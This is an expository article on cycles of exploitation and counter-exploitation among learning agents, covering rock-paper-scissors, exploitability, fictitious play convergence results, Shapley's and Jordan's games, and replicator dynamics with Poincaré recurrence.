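# Cycles of exploitation and counter-exploitation among learning agents

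## How exploiting an opponent creates an opening for the next exploiter

Cycles of exploitation and counter-exploitation are patterns of play among agents that learn from one another's behaviour. In game theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives a payoff that depends partly on what others choose, such as a person at a card table, a poker program or a firm's pricing software. An agent that notices a habit in an opponent can earn more by playing against it, but this adjustment is a new habit that someone else can exploit. Sometimes the strategy that beats the exploiter would have lost to the original opponent, so the contest has no obvious end. Game theorists, biologists, economists and AI researchers have all encountered the question of whether such contests settle down, cycle or consume ever more resources, though they usually describe it in different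 terms.

### One trip round the loop

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely. Two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner takes one point from the loser, and equal choices score nothing. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
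| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player's payoffs are the same numbers with opposite signs, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such games are called zero-sum, and all others are general-sum. Pricing is general-sum, since two shops in a price war can both lose money.

Suppose player A plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, picking at random in every round. A rule like this, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, is a mixed strategy. Player B watches for long enough to learn A's three frequencies and then works out what each action would earn per round:

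- Rock: (½ × 0) + (¼ × −1) + (¼ × 1) = 0
- Paper: (½ × 1) + (¼ × 0) + (¼ × −1) = +0.25
- Scissors: (½ × −1) + (¼ × 1) + (¼ × 0) = −0.25

Always playing paper is therefore B's best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. Occasionally playing rock or scissors would only lower B's average payoff.

B now wins an average of 0.25 points a round from A by playing paper every time. Player C easily spots this pattern and plays scissors, which wins a point from B every round, four times what B wins from A. B is an exploiter, a strategy tuned to beat a particular opponent, and C is a counter-exploiter, a strategy tuned to beat that exploiter. A player who always plays rock then wins a point a round from C, and one who always plays paper wins a point a round from the rock player, which brings play back to B's strategy.

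A can also beat C without changing its mixture. Against C's constant scissors, that mixture wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, which makes a non-transitive cycle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines such a cycle as a list of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The shortest possible cycle has three strategies, and large games contain far longer ones.

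Cycles also make it impossible to give each strategy a score such that the higher score always wins. Such scores are possible when "beats" is transitive, meaning that a strategy beats everything that the strategies it beats can beat. Klimenko (2015) shows in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* that when there is a cycle, the order of at least two competitors depends on which others are in the comparison group. B does better than A head-to-head, but against a group of scissors players, A earns 0.25 a round and B loses 1.

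### What safety costs

Player D plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Against an opponent's rock, D wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws the rest, for an average score of zero. The average is also zero against paper and scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three, so nobody can exploit D. D doesn't exploit anyone either, including A, even though a player who exploited A's preference for rock would gain an average of 0.25 a round.

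In rock-paper-scissors, if both players mix equally among the three actions, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, because at least one action earns more than zero on average against any uneven mixture. An opponent playing the best response would therefore win on average, and the player with the uneven mixture could do better by switching to equal mixing, which earns zero.

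*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives the matching measure of weakness, called exploitability. In a zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is the player's average payoff at equilibrium, *v*, minus what the strategy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is zero, so A's exploitability is 0.25, D's is 0 and B's is 1. B beats A but is four times as exploitable.

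B did not have to go that far. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns 0.167 a round from A, two-thirds of the full gain, and limits B's average loss to any opponent to 0.333 a round, one-third of the full exposure. Poker has a similar tradeoff. Johanson and his co-authors computed responses by assuming that the opponent follows an estimated strategy with probability *p* and plays freely otherwise. Lowering *p* slightly from 1 greatly reduced exploitability while giving up only a small part of the winnings. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against one strongly deviating opponent in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, setting *p* = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain at 6% of its exploitability. The tradeoff varied a lot between opponents, and a cautious exploiter can still be exploited, though for less.

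The full best response is as brittle in a real game as in the toy one. Johanson and colleagues built seven exploiters for two-player Texas hold'em, each from a record of one program's play, and ran them against all seven programs. Every exploiter beat its own target. The largest win was against a weak program called A60, which lost 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand to its exploiter, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. But that exploiter lost to each of the other six programs, and the other six exploiters all lost to A60. A near-equilibrium player lost to none of the seven programs, but won only 93 from A60. Equilibrium play wins nothing in rock-paper-scissors, but it can win in poker because some blunders lose to an equilibrium player even though it doesn't try to exploit them.

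B also knew A's frequencies. A real player usually has to estimate how an opponent will act from a limited sample, and this estimate is called an opponent model. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. The natural model is that the opponent will keep playing in those proportions, and the best response is scissors, worth an average of 0.35 a round if the model is right. The model may be wrong by chance, because the opponent has since changed strategy, or because the opponent misled the player on purpose. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a poker player who starts out extremely conservative to mislead the other side, waits for them to adjust, and then exploits that adjustment by turning aggressive.

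In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022), trained agents that adapted to one exploiter became easier for a second one to exploit.

Playing the equilibrium is safe in two-player zero-sum games, because the equilibrium strategy guarantees *v* against any opponent. Ganzfried and Sun point out that this guarantee does not carry over to general-sum games or to games with three or more players. Such a game may have several equilibria, and a player who follows one while the others follow another, or none, has no such guarantee.

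### Settling, cycling and escalating

A sequence of exploiters can go three ways, and the words for them need fixed meanings.

Learning converges when the players' strategies, or the averages of those strategies, stop changing. The averages can converge even when current play does not. Suppose two players cycle from paper to scissors to rock, spending equally long on each. Each player's time average, meaning the frequency of each action over the whole history, approaches the equilibrium of one-third each. Their current play never settles, and at nearly every moment an opponent could win a point a round against it. Fictitious play, a learning rule that best-responds to the average of the opponent's past actions, can produce this pattern.

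In cycling, old strategies become effective again. In escalation, each newcomer beats all its predecessors, and the resources spent keep rising.

Recent results alone cannot distinguish cycling from escalation, because in both the newcomer always beats the incumbent. Cliff and Miller (1995) addressed this problem in *Tracking the Red Queen*, using simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. They kept the best individual of every generation and played it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. A cross-play table extends this to every generation against every other, including later ones.

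In the two invented examples below, each cell gives the row generation's average payoff per round against the column generation. The first example has five generations of rock-paper-scissors players, and each generation plays the best response to the one before it.

| | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 1 (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gen 2 (paper) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
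| Gen 3 (scissors) | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Gen 4 (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gen 5 (paper) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the second, five generations play some other game, one in which skill can accumulate.

| | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Gen 2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gen 3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
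| Gen 4 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Gen 5 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |

Generation 5 beats generation 4 in both tables. In the first table, its results from right to left are win, loss, draw, win, and the same values form diagonal stripes across the whole grid. In the second table, it beats every other generation, and beats the oldest by the largest margin. If the strategies had converged, the later rows would be identical.

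Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, collected 22 published plots of Cliff and Miller's kind and found 8 that showed progress, 4 that showed none, 10 irregular patchworks and none with regular stripes. To find out what a patchwork means, they evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. When each player was a set of three probabilities, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the stripes appeared. When each player was a small program that reacted to its opponent's last move, the populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot became a patchwork. Random drift also produced a patchwork when they switched selection off, so that players reproduced regardless of score. The order of events distinguished the two cases. Under selection, one population's shift to rock always led to paper in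 the other, while under drift the two populations changed independently. A patchwork is therefore weak evidence of cycling unless someone has also checked what the strategies were doing.

An agent that beats its ancestors may still lose to unfamiliar opponents. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents, and estimate the last using opponents from independent runs. They evolved simulated predator and prey robots in 40 runs, ten for each of four training methods. All four methods made progress in the long run, but only one, which discards changes that help only against the current opponents, improved without reversals. Even that method produced a generally strong predator with a weakness that one prey robot exploited, moving back and forth so that the predator spun harmlessly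 on the spot.

Biologists run the same kind of test on hosts and parasites from different dates. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, viruses from horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier, which fits cycling. Bacteria and viruses that evolve together in the laboratory more often show cumulative gains on both sides, so whether much the same contest leads to cycling or cumulative gains can depend on the environment.

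A cross-play table cannot establish escalation on its own, because payoffs don't show what resources the players used. The second table would look the same whether all five generations used equal computing, in which case the later ones are simply better, or each needed twice as much as the last, in which case the contest is an escalation. Limits on resources can also turn an escalation into a cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock recount an example from the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, in which predators grow to swallow prey and prey grow to avoid being swallowed. Each side has a size beyond which growth does more harm than good. Once the side with the higher limit has outgrown the other, selection quickly shrinks the smaller side. If the two ever return to their starting sizes, the race can begin again.

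Several kinds of evidence bear on how often each pattern occurs. Mathematical results can prove what a particular learning rule must do in a particular class of games. Measurements of real games show how many cycles exist, but not whether learners fall into them. Tournaments and laboratory play show what programs and people do under known rules. In experiments with trained agents, researchers can store every version and test each one against all the others. Records of deployed pricing, bidding and trading software are the most commercially relevant evidence, but cycling and escalation are hardest to tell apart there because outsiders can rarely replay a company's old strategy against its new rivals.

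## Learning by best-responding to the past

In the rock-paper-scissors example, B watched A for a while and then played against A's habits. Fictitious play makes a rule of this and applies it to both players from the first round. George W. Brown, in work for the RAND Corporation, published it in 1951 as a method for computing the equilibria of zero-sum games. In every round, each player

1. counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far,
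2. assumes that the opponent will now mix actions in those proportions, and
3. plays a best response to that mixture.

Both players choose at the same time, add the new choices to their counts and repeat. The first choice is arbitrary. Step 2 assumes that the opponent's habits never change, which is wrong whenever the opponent is learning too.

The player can apply the same rule more simply by keeping a running total of what each action would have earned against all the opponent's past choices, then playing the action with the highest total.

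### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players open with rock and break ties between equally good moves in the order rock, paper, scissors. They then have identical histories and always make the same choice, so one table describes both.

| Round | Opponent's past rock, paper, scissors | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock (tie) |
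| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 | Paper (tie) |
| 5 | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | +1 | +2 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 3, 1 | −2 | 0 | +2 | Scissors |
| 7 | 1, 3, 2 | −1 | −1 | +2 | Scissors |
| 8 | 1, 3, 3 | 0 | −2 | +2 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1, 3, 4 | +1 | −3 | +2 | Scissors |
| 10 | 1, 3, 5 | +2 | −4 | +2 | Rock (tie) |

The players choose rock once, paper three times and scissors five times, and the rock run that starts in round 10 lasts seven rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the general pattern, in which each run is two rounds longer than the one before. The runs lengthen because the next action starts further behind each time. Rock's total is 5 points below that of scissors when the scissors run begins, and paper's total is 6 points below that of rock when the rock run begins. Paper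 then gains only one point a round.

The runs get longer, but each new run makes up a smaller share of the history. After 900 rounds each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. After 90,000 rounds the shares are 33.1%, 33.3% and 33.6%. An opponent could win at most 0.022 points a round against a player who mixed in the 900-round proportions, and at most 0.0022 against one who mixed in the 90,000-round proportions.

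Current play remains fully exploitable. Both players start a run of 61 rocks in round 901 and a run of 601 in round 90,001. An opponent who knows the rule can predict even when they will switch moves.

### Robinson's theorem

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951), Julia Robinson proved that when both players best-respond to past play, their time averages converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This holds whatever the players' first choices and however they break ties. The exploitability of each average therefore shrinks to zero.

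The word "set" matters when a game has more than one equilibrium. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games in which a player's averages approach the set but never settle anywhere in it. In one small example, the row player receives these amounts from the column player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

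In equilibrium, the row player can play row 1 with any probability from a quarter to three quarters. While the row player's past share of row 1 is inside that range, the column player's best response is column 3, which gives the row player the same payoff from either row. The row with the higher running total therefore stays ahead, and the row player repeats it until the share leaves the range. The column player then switches to a column that favours the other row. Moon proves that if a player's equilibrium strategies all use every action and form a set with the same dimension as the player's whole strategy space, no tie-breaking rule can make the average settle when the player starts outside that set.

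### How long the averages take

Researchers usually measure progress by the duality gap, which is the sum of the exploitabilities of the two players' average strategies. In rock-paper-scissors the gap after *t* rounds is proportional to 1/√*t*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Robinson's argument implies a much weaker guarantee for games in general. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, the gap shrinks at least as fast as *t* to the power −1/(*m*+*n*−2). With ten actions each, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game, and for 55 years nobody proved or refuted it.

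Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the version of the conjecture that lets players break ties however they like. In their game, both players choose a number from 1 to *n*, and the column player pays the row player one point if the numbers match. Ties are frequent, and Daskalakis and Pan break each one to keep the gap large. For three numbers, they hold one number back and run a slow two-number contest on the others, then restore the balance and repeat with a longer contest. For larger *n*, they nest contests in the same way, and the gap shrinks only as *t* to the power −1/*n*.

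This left open whether the slowness came from the game or from the contrived tie-breaking. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono had shown by 2021 that the same games obey Karlin's rate if each player always breaks ties in a fixed order. But Wang then built a ten-action game with no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks only as *t* to the power −1/3. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players spend a long stretch in one copy, then move to the second and third. By the time they return to the first, the payoffs linking the copies have cancelled much of the progress made in the earlier stretch.

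For any negative power of *t*, there is a game in which the gap shrinks more slowly. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved that for every whole number *k* of at least 2, there is a game in which the gap shrinks as *t* to the power −1/*k*, again without ties after the first round. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The game for a given *k* has (*k*+1)² − 5 actions per player. With 76 actions per player, *k* is 8, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

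These games were constructed to make convergence slow. Daskalakis and Pan ran preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs, breaking ties at random, and convergence appeared to follow Karlin's rate. Nobody yet knows which features of a game guarantee that rate. When two players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, their average strategies always approach equilibrium, but there is no general limit on how long this takes.

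### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem encouraged the view that equilibrium was what learning players would eventually reach. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, described a general-sum game in which fictitious play fails even on average. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, give it in its simplest form, with one payoff matrix for each player:

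| Row's payoffs (A) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Column's payoffs (B) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Row's payoff matrix A is the 3×3 identity matrix, and Column's payoff matrix B is the same matrix with its ones shifted one column to the right. Row scores 1 by matching Column's number, while Column scores 1 by choosing the number after Row's, with 1 following 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time, and each earns an average of ⅓.

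Under fictitious play, Row chooses the number that Column has chosen most often, and Column chooses the successor of Row's most frequent number. Suppose both players start with 1 and keep their current action whenever it ties for best. Column soon moves to 2, Row follows, Column moves to 3, and so on around a loop of six profiles, where a profile is one action for each player. The right-hand columns give the number of consecutive rounds at each profile.

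| Row's and Column's actions | Who scores | First lap | Second lap | Third lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Row | 1 | 29 | 315 |
| 1, 2 | Column | 2 | 44 | 463 |
| 2, 2 | Row | 4 | 66 | 680 |
| 2, 3 | Column | 7 | 98 | 998 |
| 3, 3 | Row | 12 | 145 | 1,464 |
| 3, 1 | Column | 19 | 214 | 2,147 |

The 98 rounds at (2, 3) on the second lap show where the lengths come from. Row plays 2 until Column's count of 3s exceeds its count of 2s, and the count of 3s is 97 behind when the run begins. Of that gap, 66 comes from the previous run, at (2, 2). Another 29 comes from the run at (1, 1), when Column was adding to the 1s, which the 2s later had to overtake. The remaining 2 arise because one count twice had to pass another by one. After the first few runs, each run's length is the sum of the previous run's length, the length of the run three before the current one, and 3.

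A sequence like this soon grows by a nearly constant factor *r*, which must satisfy *r*³ = *r*² + 1. This gives growth of about 1.47 times per run and 9.9 times per lap. In rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last.

When each run is 1.47 times as long as the one before, the latest run always makes up about 32% of the history, so each new run moves the averages as much as earlier runs did. Over time, the share of a player's moves that go to any one action keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% and never settles at 33%.

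The players fail to reach equilibrium, but both do better than they would there. One of them scores in every round of the loop, so together they earn 1 a round, against ⅔ at equilibrium. Each player's average payoff varies between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with ⅓ at equilibrium.

The averages can also converge outside zero-sum games. They do so in potential games, where all players' incentives follow a single shared function, and in two-player games where one player has only two actions, apart from some degenerate cases. Wu and co-authors add to this list the three-by-three games in which neither player has a mixture that would make the opponent indifferent among all three actions. Shapley's game has such mixtures, as does another three-by-three game they plot, in which the averages wander along a far less regular path than in Shapley's game.

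### Jordan's game

In 1993, James Jordan found an even smaller game with the same behaviour. Three players stand in a circle and each shows heads or tails. A player wins a point by showing a different side from the next player in the circle. At equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability and wins half the time, so the three together average 1.5 points a round.

Whenever the three coins are not all alike, exactly two players win. The third wants to turn their coin over, because doing so makes them a winner and one of the others the loser. Play moves from heads, heads, tails to tails, heads, tails, then to tails, heads, heads, and returns to its starting point after six such moves. The total payoff is always 2 on this loop.

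The difference can be far larger. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that, for a family of such games, total payoffs on the loop can exceed those at equilibrium by any factor, a result recounted in Biggar and Shames's *Preference graphs* (2025). Unequal prizes are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a winner who shows heads gets 1 point and a winner who shows tails gets 9. Every profile on the loop has one winner of each kind, so the players together earn 10 points a round. At equilibrium, each must show heads one time in ten to keep the others indifferent between heads and tails, and the three together average 2.7 points a round.

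A designer who forced these players to stop cycling would make them much worse off. This result depends on the players sharing some interests, since in a zero-sum game their payoffs always add up to zero.

### Which cycles last

Shapley specified the game by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the exact payoffs did not matter. The preference graph represents rankings of this kind. Each node is a profile, and an arrow connects two profiles that differ in one player's action, pointing to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all be reached from one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. The simplest case is a single profile with no outgoing arrow, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

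Some alternatives have equal payoffs in the tables of zeros and ones above, so the graph is clearer for another game in Shapley's family. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Each of the six profiles worth 3 points in total has exactly one arrow out, to the next profile in the loop. Every arrow from the three profiles worth nothing leads into the loop. The loop is therefore the game's only sink equilibrium. Jordan's game has the same structure, with arrows leading from the all-heads and all-tails profiles into its loop of six.

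Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which cycles learners can follow stably. A cycle is stable in their sense if players starting anywhere in a range of nearby points follow it forever, and eventually divide their time in the same proportions whichever of those points they started from. They use a continuous-time version of fictitious play, in which players can switch strategies at any moment.

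While nobody switches, each action's running total changes at a constant rate. The totals at one switch are therefore a linear function of the totals at the previous switch, and a matrix can express that function. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows in a cycle gives a single matrix that converts the totals at the start of a lap into the totals at its end. The test looks for a set of totals that one lap multiplies by a common factor λ without altering their proportions. These totals are an eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. The cycle is stable if

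- λ is larger than 1 and larger in size than every other eigenvalue, and
- players who start from these totals do follow the cycle, spending some time at every profile.

For Shapley's game with zeros and ones, λ is the lap factor of about 9.9. The test runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows only as a power of the size of the game and the length of the cycle. But it needs a candidate cycle. It is an open problem whether there is a similarly fast way to find a stable cycle, or to tell if a game has one.

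Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that exactly the same cycles are stable under replicator dynamics, a smoother rule under which every action keeps some probability and the more successful ones gain at the expense of the rest. At first the two rules behave differently, because a best-responder never plays an action that is slightly behind, while a smooth learner still plays it often. On a stable cycle, though, the totals and the gaps between them grow by the factor λ every lap. The smooth learner then puts nearly all its probability on the leading action except for brief periods around each switch, so the two kinds of learner follow almost the same path. Shapley's loop therefore does not depend on using the cruder rule.

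In some cases, the graph alone is enough to determine that a cycle is stable. A cycle of more than four profiles is stable if it is a sink equilibrium, whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs, as in Shapley's and Jordan's games. Play behaves differently in cycles of four profiles, such as the one in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each lap of that cycle leaves the gaps between the totals unchanged, so the laps don't get longer and the averages converge to equilibrium. Krishna and Sjöström (1998), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, had shown that this convergence does not generally extend to equilibria in which both players mix more than two actions.

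### Predicting the average of the cycle

Even if learners cycle forever, an observer might want to predict how often they will use each action. In Shapley's game, the averages of past play trace a closed figure with straight sides, called the Shapley polygon. Under ordinary fictitious play, each lap around the polygon takes longer than the last, so there is no long-run average over it. If players instead discount older rounds at a constant rate, every lap takes the same time and the average over one lap is well defined.

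Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins proposed this time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP, in 2009 as a rival to the Nash equilibrium for games in which learners move away from the equilibrium. Like a unique equilibrium, it gives a single prediction, but one derived from how people might learn. The two predictions are the same in Shapley's own game, because its symmetry gives each action a probability of one third under both. Experimenters therefore need less symmetrical games to compare them, and some have tested such games in the laboratory.

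### Do random starts solve the problem?

*Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) appears to contradict much of this. Ganzfried used the game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, with the actions numbered differently. Each player began with a random mixture instead of an opening action, and this mixture counted as one round of history. In 33,403 of 100,000 runs, each lasting 100,000 rounds, the final averages were so close to equilibrium that neither player could gain even 0.0001 by unilaterally changing strategy.

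Ganzfried calculated each player's average frequencies within a single run rather than pooling the runs, so one pair of learners reaches the equilibrium frequencies about one time in three. The full procedure repeats the process from several starting points and keeps the run with the smallest remaining gain. That is a reasonable way to compute an equilibrium, but two people playing each other cannot restart and keep the best run.

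Working through the first converging start on Ganzfried's list by hand shows that both players change their action every round. In the numbering of the table above, they cycle from (1, 3) to (3, 2) to (2, 1) and back. These are the three profiles in which both players earn nothing. Each player uses each action in exactly a third of the rounds, so the averages match the equilibrium. But each player earns 0 every round, whereas at equilibrium each would earn an average of 1. By contrast, the two-thirds of pairs that fail to converge share 3 points every round.

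The same arithmetic explains the success rate. If the first round lands on one of the three worthless profiles, the players never leave those three, and the run succeeds. A random start makes all nine profiles equally likely, so about 33,333 of 100,000 runs should succeed, and Ganzfried counted 33,403.

*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes the same three-profile loop, with the actions numbered so that players enter it when they open with the same action. Ganzfried, however, found that no pure opening led to convergence. The difference probably comes from ties. After a pure opening on the loop, all the running totals are equal every third round. If both players break these ties by choosing the lowest-numbered action, they stay on the loop in Chen and colleagues' numbering but leave it in Ganzfried's.

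The loop also depends on both players repeatedly switching in the same round. The preference graph has no arrows for these double switches, and in continuous time almost every starting point leads the players to switch one at a time. From random starts, the players' average play therefore reaches Shapley's equilibrium, while their actual play stays in a three-step cycle in which each player keeps expecting to earn about 1 and earns nothing.

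## Learning by gradual adjustment

Fictitious play switches abruptly from one action to another, while many other learning rules keep a probability for every action and change it only a little after each round. These gradual learners also follow Shapley's cycle, so the cycle does not depend on abrupt switching. In zero-sum games, their average play usually converges, as it does in fictitious play, but whether their current play settles depends on small details of the rule.

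### From running totals to probabilities

Multiplicative weights uses the same running totals as fictitious play, but gives every action some probability instead of playing only the leader. After each round, the player multiplies the probability *x*ᵢ of each action *i* by a factor that depends on *v*ᵢ, the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current mixture, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

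new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ e^(η*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ e^(η*v*ⱼ)

The step size η sets how fast the player learns. If η is 0.1 and the player started with equal probabilities, an action whose total is 5 points ahead of another's is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. With a very large η, the action with the highest total gets nearly all the probability, as in fictitious play.

If the steps become ever smaller and more frequent, the rule turns into the replicator equation:

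d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)

Here *v̄* is the average payoff of the player's mixture. An action becomes more probable when its payoff is above this average and less probable when its payoff is below it. Biologists use the same equation for populations, with *x*ᵢ as the share of animals of type *i* and payoffs as reproductive success.

### No-regret learning

A player's regret is the average payoff that the best single action in hindsight would have earned, minus the average payoff the player received. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero or below, whatever the opponents do.

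Fictitious play fails this test. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the rule can predict and beat every move, so the learner averages −1 per round. The totals that the three fixed actions would have earned always sum to zero, so the best of them would have earned at least 0, and the learner's regret is at least 1 per round.

If the step size shrinks over time, the regret of multiplicative weights falls in proportion to 1/√*t* in the worst case. Regret falls faster under the continuous version, the replicator equation. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) gives a bound that works out to (ln *n*)/*t* for this equation with *n* actions. With three actions, the regret after 100 units of time is at most 0.011.

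In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Player 1's regret limits how much more player 1 could have earned by playing any fixed action against player 2's average strategy, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. Adding the two limits cancels the payoffs the players actually received, because one player's gain was the other's loss. This leaves the duality gap of the average strategies, which is therefore no larger than the sum of the two regrets.

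In general-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees much less. The history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over profiles from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and his co-authors cite an example in which such a distribution puts all its weight on actions that are strictly worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. In some of these games, an opponent can also profit by planning around a no-regret learner.

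A regret bound also leaves open what the players do from one round to the next.

### A closed loop in rock-paper-scissors

Consider a large population in which shares *r*, *p* and *s* play rock, paper and scissors against randomly chosen members. Rock earns *s* − *p*, paper earns *r* − *s* and scissors earns *p* − *r*. The population's average payoff is zero, since every win is someone else's loss, so the replicator equation becomes

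- d*r*/d*t* = *r*(*s* − *p*)
- d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*r* − *s*)
- d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*p* − *r*)

The growth rate of the product *rps* is the sum of the three growth rates, (*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*), which is zero, so the product never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27, so a population that starts anywhere else never reaches equilibrium.

Suppose the population starts with player A's mixture from the first example, half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors. The product of the three shares is 1/32. Paper gains at first, then scissors, then rock, until the population returns to where it began. This cycle repeats forever, with each share swinging between 19.1% and 50%, but each share averages one-third over a cycle. Rock's share is the same at the end of a cycle as at the start, so its growth rate *s* − *p* must average zero, which means paper and scissors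 have equal averages. The same argument applies to the other pairs.

The equations also describe two players who start with the same mixture and both follow the replicator equation, because they always face identical payoffs.

### Poincaré recurrence

Two players with different starting mixtures usually do not follow such a simple loop, because it takes four numbers to specify both mixtures and a path through four dimensions need not close. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if two players follow the replicator equation in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (one in which every action has positive probability), then from almost every starting point they return arbitrarily close to that point, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who proved the underlying theorem in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

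The proof has two ingredients, and it works with the differences between each player's running totals instead of with the probabilities.

1. **Volume is preserved.** Imagine a small cloud of starting points. A player's totals change at a rate that depends on the opponent's mixture but not on the player's own. Motion of this kind can stretch and bend the cloud, but its volume stays the same.
2. **Orbits are bounded.** A combined measure of the players' distance from equilibrium stays constant. In rock-paper-scissors this amounts to a constant product of all six probabilities, so none of them can get close to zero and the totals can't drift far apart.

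If we record the cloud's position at regular intervals, the copies all have the same volume and lie in the same bounded region. There isn't room for them all to be separate, so two must overlap. If we run both backwards until the earlier one is the original cloud, they still overlap, so some path that began in the cloud has returned to it.

The theorem covers a family of rules called follow the regularized leader, in which players maximise their total payoff minus a penalty that keeps the mixture smooth. The two players can use different penalties. The theorem also covers networks of players in pairwise zero-sum contests, as long as the equilibrium is interior.

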